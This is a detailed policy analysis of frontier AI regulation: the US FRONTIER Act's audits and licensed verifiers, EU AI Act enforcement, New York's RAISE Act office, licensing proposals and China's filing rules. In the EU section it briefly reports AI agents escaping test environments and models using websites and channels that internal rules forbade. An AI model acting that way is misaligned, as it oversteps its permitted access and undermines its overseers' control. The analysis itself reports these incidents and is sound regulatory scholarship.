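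The draft would have required audits twice a year and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By contrast, IAPP says, the state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. Under the draft, a developer that refused to let an auditor in for a month could have owed about $30 million.

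In return, the draft would have overridden for three years any state or local law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws, such as those on fraud, would still have applied.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It splits the audits between two tiers of developer, based on revenue and AI development spending in the previous three years. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Measuring spending brings in well-funded startups that SB 53 puts in its lower tier because they have little revenue.

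#### The annual compliance audit

Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would have to show competence and employ or contract with people who understand frontier models, but it would not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

The developer would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. The developer could require the auditor to work on site and could restrict copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

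#### The adequacy assessment

Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the developer used only internally, which are currently the hardest for outsiders to check.

The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems. The verifier would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response. If the verifier later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have a week to tell the government.

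The bill defines adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be a weak standard. If a verifier compared only expected values, a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage would count as a $1 billion cost, and a model with $2 billion in expected benefits would pass. The definition also leaves a private company to weigh the profits and medical advances from a model against the people it might kill. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which might make the test stricter.

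Failing an assessment would not itself bring a penalty. The bill would penalize developers that don't hire a verifier, refuse it access, miss a required report or mislead the government about their response. A developer could apparently answer a bad report by saying it planned to do very little, although the regulations could make some corrective action mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

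#### Enforcement and preemption

The FRONTIER Act keeps the draft's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its transparency and audit rules, and it allows injunctions. The US attorney general or any state attorney general who had opted into the system could sue, but a federal suit would block or pause a state suit over the same violation. A developer that defied an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill.

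The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. This preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but the summary doesn't mention an expiry date.

States would get stricter incident reporting in exchange for giving up these laws. The federal bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt, and to do so within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. But California would lose SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies wherever a developer makes them. The bill's general ban covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are inaccurate. States could still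 use general consumer protection law, as California is doing against OpenAI.

The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). At about the same time, MLex described federal legislation as stalled. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

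Preemption is part of the difficulty. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" during the debate over the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also calls for changes.

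### What each law would have an auditor certify

| Law or bill | Framework followed | Framework adequate | Model safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required yearly from 2028 | Not required | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | No audit required, but covered audits must address it where relevant | Not required | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| June draft | Required twice a year | Required twice a year | Not required |
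| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Required yearly | Not required | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Required yearly | Required at least every six months | No certificate, but the verifier must refer imminent catastrophic risks |

None of these laws requires an auditor to certify that a model is safe before its release. This is probably sensible, since nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability. But a developer could advertise a clean compliance audit as proof that its model is safe, and many readers would believe it.

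### The case for outside auditors

The main argument for audits is that they get someone independent inside the company. An auditor with access to staff, logs and unreleased models could find a skipped test before anyone is hurt. The state wouldn't have to hire the auditor or match an AI company's salaries.

Supporters often compare this to financial auditing. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told a hearing on AB 1405 that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements," according to Citizen Portal. Investors don't rely only on a company's word about its profits, and supporters see even less reason for the public to rely only on a developer's word about the risk of biological weapons.

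Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he argues that regulation has to adapt as models and best practices change. Verifiers can update their tests far more quickly than Congress can amend a statute.

Theorists of "regulatory markets" go further. They want government to set the outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and to license private bodies that compete to find the best way of checking it. A verifier with a cheaper or more revealing test would win business, so competition would improve the tests. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this design, because each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill for creating a competitive market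 of verifiers. Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

Some supporters would profit from these laws. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, backed AB 1405 in 2025. Werner (2025) reported this on the company's own website in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*. The firm may be right, but its support is weak evidence that the audits would work.

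Support from the companies that would face the checks is more telling. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. If two leading developers are willing to have outsiders working inside the company, it is harder to argue that audits would expose too many secrets. Embedded evaluators could also see decisions as developers make them, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct them from records. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants, and it may most want to when the evaluators find something serious.

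### Are there enough qualified auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told the hearing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Third-party audits of AI systems were still new when legislators first considered the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025).

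Qualified auditors are scarce because many of the people who could judge a frontier model's safeguards already work for a developer. Independence rules shrink the pool further.

Supporters can reply that only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the country doesn't need thousands of auditors. Illinois has left 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialist work, and would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report each year on whether there were enough verifiers. A legal requirement for audits would also create demand for auditors, which should attract people to the field.

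These replies work well for compliance audits, which need ordinary auditing skills and some technical help. They are less convincing for adequacy assessments, because having more auditors wouldn't settle the scientific disagreements about what a good safeguard is. The FRONTIER Act would deal with the shortage partly by delaying adequacy assessments until a year after the government first licensed a verifier with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the assessments would never start.

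### The client pays

Under all of these laws, the developer chooses its auditor, and the auditor will usually depend on the developer for fees. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the contract next year, and with so few frontier developers, it may not find another client. Competition could make this worse if auditors win business by being easy to satisfy.

The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but a client can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

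The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules are a stronger answer. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. A verifier that depended on its licence would therefore have good reason to report problems in writing. The government would also receive the report directly, so the developer couldn't suppress it.

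This works only if the government finds out about the bad safeguards and is willing to revoke a licence when few other verifiers are available. A more direct solution, which none of these laws adopts, would be to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this can make reports more accurate.

### An audit as a shield from liability

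A developer might also use a clean audit to defend itself in court after its model hurt someone. SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can tell the jury about the audit, and the victim can argue that it was poor or irrelevant.

That seems a reasonable compromise. A voluntary system needs some reward for joining, and a company that invited outside scrutiny was probably more careful than one that refused it. But a jury may give a narrow compliance audit more weight than it deserves.

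The FRONTIER Act's shield is much stronger, but it protects the verifier. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed verifier for carelessness, only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

The argument for immunity is that one disaster could bankrupt any auditor, so without immunity few firms would take the work and insurers might refuse to cover them. But the threat of being sued helps keep auditors careful, and the bill would rely almost entirely on the licensing office to do that instead. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance with government backing above a certain amount, might have attracted auditors while still leaving them some financial risk.

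## A standing regulator supervises without approving each model

Supporters of supervision want a permanent public body of specialists that monitors AI developers all year and can order them to fix problems. Developers would not need its approval before each release. Bank supervision works roughly this way. A bank doesn't need permission for each loan, but government examiners can read its books and tell it to change its practices.

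The European Union has the fullest version of this kind of regulator for AI. New York has set up an office with some of the same functions, and some members of Congress want a federal body.

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has two main sets of rules for developers. One covers AI systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or helping to run a power grid. The other covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents.

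The Act calls systems in the first group high-risk. The rules for these systems mostly address unfair or unsafe decisions, not catastrophes. They require providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

Most providers will check their own compliance, under a procedure Article 43 calls "internal control". The provider reviews its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the system, as makers of toys and lifts do. Like American carmakers, the provider self-certifies against rules the government writes.

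Some providers need a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has designated. A company selling facial recognition must use one unless it has fully applied officially recognised technical standards. AI built into a medical device or another regulated product goes through the procedure required by the law on that product, which often involves a notified body. Notified bodies have missed serious defects in medical devices.

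A provider can also decide for itself that its system isn't high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system in one of the listed sensitive areas if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify, but a system that profiles individuals never does. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the provider to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can ask for the reasons and overrule the provider. The provider risks a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

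None of this is compulsory yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, are closer to what SB 53 covers. Every provider must document its model, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

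Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The provider must test the model, including by organised attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

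European law is stricter than SB 53 in that Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them. A developer that fully follows a weak safety plan has complied with SB 53 but could be in breach of European law.

The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework, much as they do under SB 53, and also send the regulator a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*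 (2026). Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does the work, and its powers increase in severity:

- Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient.
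- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

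The Commission can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the Act doesn't make a developer wait for the result, so this is supervision, not licensing. The duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices.

### What the Commission has done so far

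The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq. One asked about safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some press reports say these companies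 face safety inquiries, but they seem to confuse the two sets.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it sends a misleading answer. But Article 91 obliges model providers to supply what the Commission asks for.

The Commission contacted several companies after AI agents escaped their test environments. It mentioned OpenAI models using websites or communication channels that internal rules forbade, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays reporting by the German technology site Heise. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control.

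The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Staff, customers and members of the public can report suspected breaches through new whistleblower and complaint tools.

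Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies and that the requests were not a finding that anyone had broken the law. By early December the Commission had apparently not fined a model provider or restricted a model. That isn't surprising after four months, but it leaves open whether the Commission would use its strongest powers against a large American developer.

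### New York's office can ask but not order

New York's RAISE Act was more distinctive before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

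The amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. The two laws have the same requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents in almost the same words, so New York, too, might never hear of an AI agent that escapes but injures nobody. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

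Its main addition is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a specialist body inside the Department of Financial Services. The department is the state's banking and insurance regulator and already requires companies it regulates to certify their cybersecurity each year.

#### Registration

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people the state can contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

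Registration differs from a licence because the law has no safety test for it and doesn't mention any power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that doesn't register or that files false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The state might have better ways to enforce registration, but a spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

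#### Incident reports and new rules

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has happened, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation. In an emergency, it must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, as in California. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office only has to review the developers' reports.

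The office also receives large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The department asks for these within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office can pass incident reports and risk summaries to other agencies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It will publish an annual report from 2028.

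The office's most useful power may be writing regulations. It can add reporting and publication requirements, including requirements to disclose what happened after an incident. If DIGIT found that developers' summaries were too vague, it could probably require more detail without waiting for the legislature.

Hochul's announcement of the law promised an office that "will assess large frontier developers", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. But no section of the statute lets the office enter a developer's premises, test a model or order a correction. If the office concludes from a quarterly summary that a safeguard won't work, it can ask the developer to reconsider or refer the matter to the attorney general. Hochul is considering additions to the law, including emergency shut-off mechanisms for out-of-control models, according to Infobae's *Multas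 de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

#### The attorney general's role

The attorney general still enforces the main safety duties. The office can sue a large developer for the same kinds of breach as in California, such as making misleading statements or failing to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Harmed individuals can't sue under the act. On 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

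In New York, companies therefore write their own plans, and a specialist office reads their reports. This is still an improvement on California, where reports of internal risks go to a disaster agency with many other responsibilities.

| Power | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add new reporting duties | Legislature only | DIGIT, by regulation | Mostly by amending EU law |
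| Demand documents | Attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general, by subpoena | Commission, by request |
| Test the model | No power in the act | No power in the act | Commission |
| Order corrections or restrict a model | A court, under other law | A court, under other law | Commission |
| Maximum penalty for a safety breach | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

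### The proposals in Congress after the midterms

A federal supervisor would have more reach than a state office, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made states give up their own frontier safety rules in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. LawAI, a legal research institute, had called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should pass something like it only with narrower preemption of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

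In November 2026 Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, was rewriting it in that direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and set disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with little human involvement. If the new version keeps the July bill's emergency power to suspend or restrict models, federal officials could intervene while California, New York and Illinois kept any stricter rules.

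Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. California's deadline for reporting incidents is looser than the July bill's, but its ban on misleading statements is broader. California might lose its deadline but keep its ban if courts compared the laws one provision at a time, and might lose both if they compared the laws as a whole.

Three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, the same month. In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The effect of any of these plans would depend largely on details such as whether a company must obey an order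 while it appeals.

The midterm elections improved the prospects of a stronger law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. A new bipartisan AI safety caucus already has more than two dozen representatives. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

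But a bill of this kind could still fail. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author, hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. In September he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That timetable now looks unrealistic. Incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

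Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Democrats are well short of that. The vice president has said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. A federal supervisor seems unlikely before 2029 unless Republicans support it or the president changes his mind.

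### The case for supervision

A specialist supervisor that reads every developer's reports each quarter learns what a normal report looks like. It can notice that one company's test for biological weapons risk is much easier than everyone else's, or that the same fault has appeared at three companies. An attorney general's lawyers have less chance to build this expertise, because they might deal with an AI developer one year and a pharmacy chain the next. A private auditor sees only its own clients, and often has a duty to keep each client's information from the others.

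Supervisors can also ask questions earlier. The AI Office requested information within weeks of getting its powers, without having to accuse anyone of a breach. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in October, about three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. But California has since taken its case to court, while the Commission is still reading replies that the public can't see. Supervision may start sooner but take longer to produce a result that outsiders can judge.

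The best argument for a supervisor is probably that it can respond in proportion to the problem. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological weapons test that is too easy. Under SB 53, the developer complies by running it. The Commission could ask for the results, run a harder test and tell the developer to improve its safeguards, and it could restrict the model if the developer refused. Most companies would presumably give in early, knowing that the Commission could go further. An attorney general who finds a breach has fewer options short of a lawsuit, and a company may contest even a small change if accepting it looks like an admission of guilt.

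Supporters can add that a company with good safeguards can release its model on schedule and answer the supervisor's questions afterwards.

### Staffing, capture and political control

The most immediate objection is that governments can't hire enough people who understand frontier models. New York's DIGIT named its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at a software company. The state budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the act, some of it for IT systems, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, while the board that oversees American auditors spends nearly 40 times as much.

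That comparison is a little unfair, since the board oversees many audit firms and DIGIT will supervise only a handful of developers. Other staff from the Department of Financial Services are already helping, and the state planned to hire more people in the following months. A new research centre at Binghamton University, funded by $55 million in donations and public capital, will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Developers also pay the office's running costs, so it could grow without taking money from other public services. These arrangements may be enough for reading reports, but testing a frontier model is harder, and the Commission, which has the power to do it, is still building the facilities.

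Critics also worry about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A supervisor that deals with the same few companies every week can start to see problems as they do. Its staff may hope to work for them later, and it needs their help to understand the technology. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Cooperation is sensible when rules are new, but a supervisor can keep relying on it when enforcement is needed.

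Supervisors face less financial pressure than private auditors. An AI developer can replace an auditor that writes a harsh report, but it can't stop paying DIGIT or choose a friendlier office. Legislators can limit other pressures by making staff wait before taking industry jobs and by requiring the supervisor to publish its decisions. New York requires an annual report, but it will contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the office was tough on a particular company.

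Political control is harder to fix. A supervisor with broad discretion can go easy on a company the government likes, or punish one it dislikes. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, and enforcement against American companies could strain that relationship.

Agents at the Commerce Department, which would house the board that Schatz and Warner propose, recently spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if it had, the episode shows why critics would hesitate to make the department the only body that can discipline AI developers.

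One reply is to give the supervisor a board whose members serve fixed terms, so that no single official can drop a case. Another is to keep more than one enforcer. In New York, the governor controls the department that houses DIGIT, but voters elect the attorney general separately, so either office can act if the other won't. Preserving stronger state laws would provide the same safeguard nationally. Dealing with several authorities would cost companies money and could subject them to conflicting demands, but a federal administration friendly to the companies couldn't stop enforcement everywhere.

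Supervision also depends on the regulator finding a problem in time. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours of an order. But if the company has published the model's weights, thousands of people may already have copies that an order to the company won't recover.

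## A licence or approval before training or release

Licensing requires a developer to get the government's approval before training or releasing a model, because some models cannot be recalled after release.

Few supporters of licensing want it for all AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) would reserve it for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. That view is harder to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face.

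### The company, the training run and the release

A company licence works like a banking licence. The government checks the developer's security, staff and safety procedures, and can withdraw the licence if they deteriorate. The developer doesn't need permission for each model, so licensing causes little delay, but the government learns little about whether a particular model is dangerous.

A developer needs a training licence before starting a run above a certain size. There is no model to test yet, so officials can only judge the developer's precautions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to protect the model against theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new run. They point out that some industries already need permission at the research stage. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before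 they fly, and they must operate under restrictions. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, go through security assessments and accept inspections.

A release licence is closest to drug approval. Officials can test the finished model, so they have much better evidence than they would before training. But by then the developer has a possibly dangerous model on its servers and has spent the money to train it. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. An official would find it very hard to refuse a model that a company needed to release to pay for commitments like that. A refusal before training would cost the company less.

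### Two academic proposals

Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made an early proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). A federal agency would have to approve certain algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that there were satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

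Tutt sketched a scale of algorithms from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to Type 4, which can improve itself recursively. Only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types would face scrutiny, so most software would be exempt. The agency could also attach conditions to its approval. For example, it might approve a driving system for highways only, and a company that marketed it for city streets would be breaking the law.

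He rejected leaving the job to the states, because software crosses state lines and developers would face up to fifty different standards. He also thought courts would be slow and erratic in adapting old liability rules to new technology.

The scale defines Type 3 as an algorithm that can pass a Turing test, meaning that people can't reliably tell it from a human in conversation. Today's chatbots arguably meet this definition, including many used for routine tasks such as writing marketing emails, so it no longer works well as a licensing threshold. A licensing law needs a threshold that tracks danger more closely.

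In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), Malgieri and Pasquale start from a presumption that high-risk AI is unlawful until its developer justifies it. The developer would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. They focus mostly on systems that score, sort or watch people, and much less on systems that could cause mass casualties.

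Malgieri and Pasquale's best example is of a regulator acting late. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app, after people had come to rely on them, and many users were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that by then any choice it made would hurt someone. A check before release would have avoided that.

They would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and suggest a trigger such as a system that affects more than a million people. Licence fees could pay for the regulator. The trigger is awkward because a new product usually reaches a million people only after its release. A threshold based on computing power, as in SB 53, avoids this problem because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts.

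### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have come closest to putting licensing into a federal bill. In September 2023 they published a framework under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body. The licence would apply mainly to the company, and to keep it the company would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

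Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill as introduced set no pass mark, so a developer that handed over everything the programme required could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

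Senate negotiators have also discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would override state AI laws.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to go further than licensing with a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Some people would say current models already do this on many tasks, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how courts read the definition. WLRN also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill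 that would require developers to keep a way to shut down advanced systems but wouldn't require them to get permission before starting those systems.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, and the harm would exceed SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

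This is nearly the opposite of a licence, although the government can stop a release under either. Officials would have to prove an imminent danger to a judge, probably using evidence from evaluators whom the developer pays, whereas a licensing agency could decline to approve a model because it didn't understand it.

| Proposal | What needs permission | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
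| Tutt | Selling or distributing the most dangerous algorithms | The developer can't sell |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Selling high-risk AI systems | The developer can't sell |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Developing sophisticated general-purpose models | The company has no licence |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Nothing, but the developer must join federal testing | The release can go ahead if the developer has cooperated |
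| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nothing | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing | The release goes ahead |
| Sanders and Casar's plan | Nothing, because superintelligence would be illegal | The ban stays |

The federal government can already interrupt access to a model in some circumstances. Anthropic said that it halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export law is a poor substitute for a safety licence, since Congress didn't write it to judge whether a model is safe for Americans. The clause in Anthropic's draft that would stop other agencies from suspending models might prevent another such halt.

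### China's filing regime

China has had a form of pre-approval for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have read that broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The Chinese term for the process translates as "filing", but the authorities can send an application back. A company that launches a covered service to the public without completing the process risks an order to suspend it.

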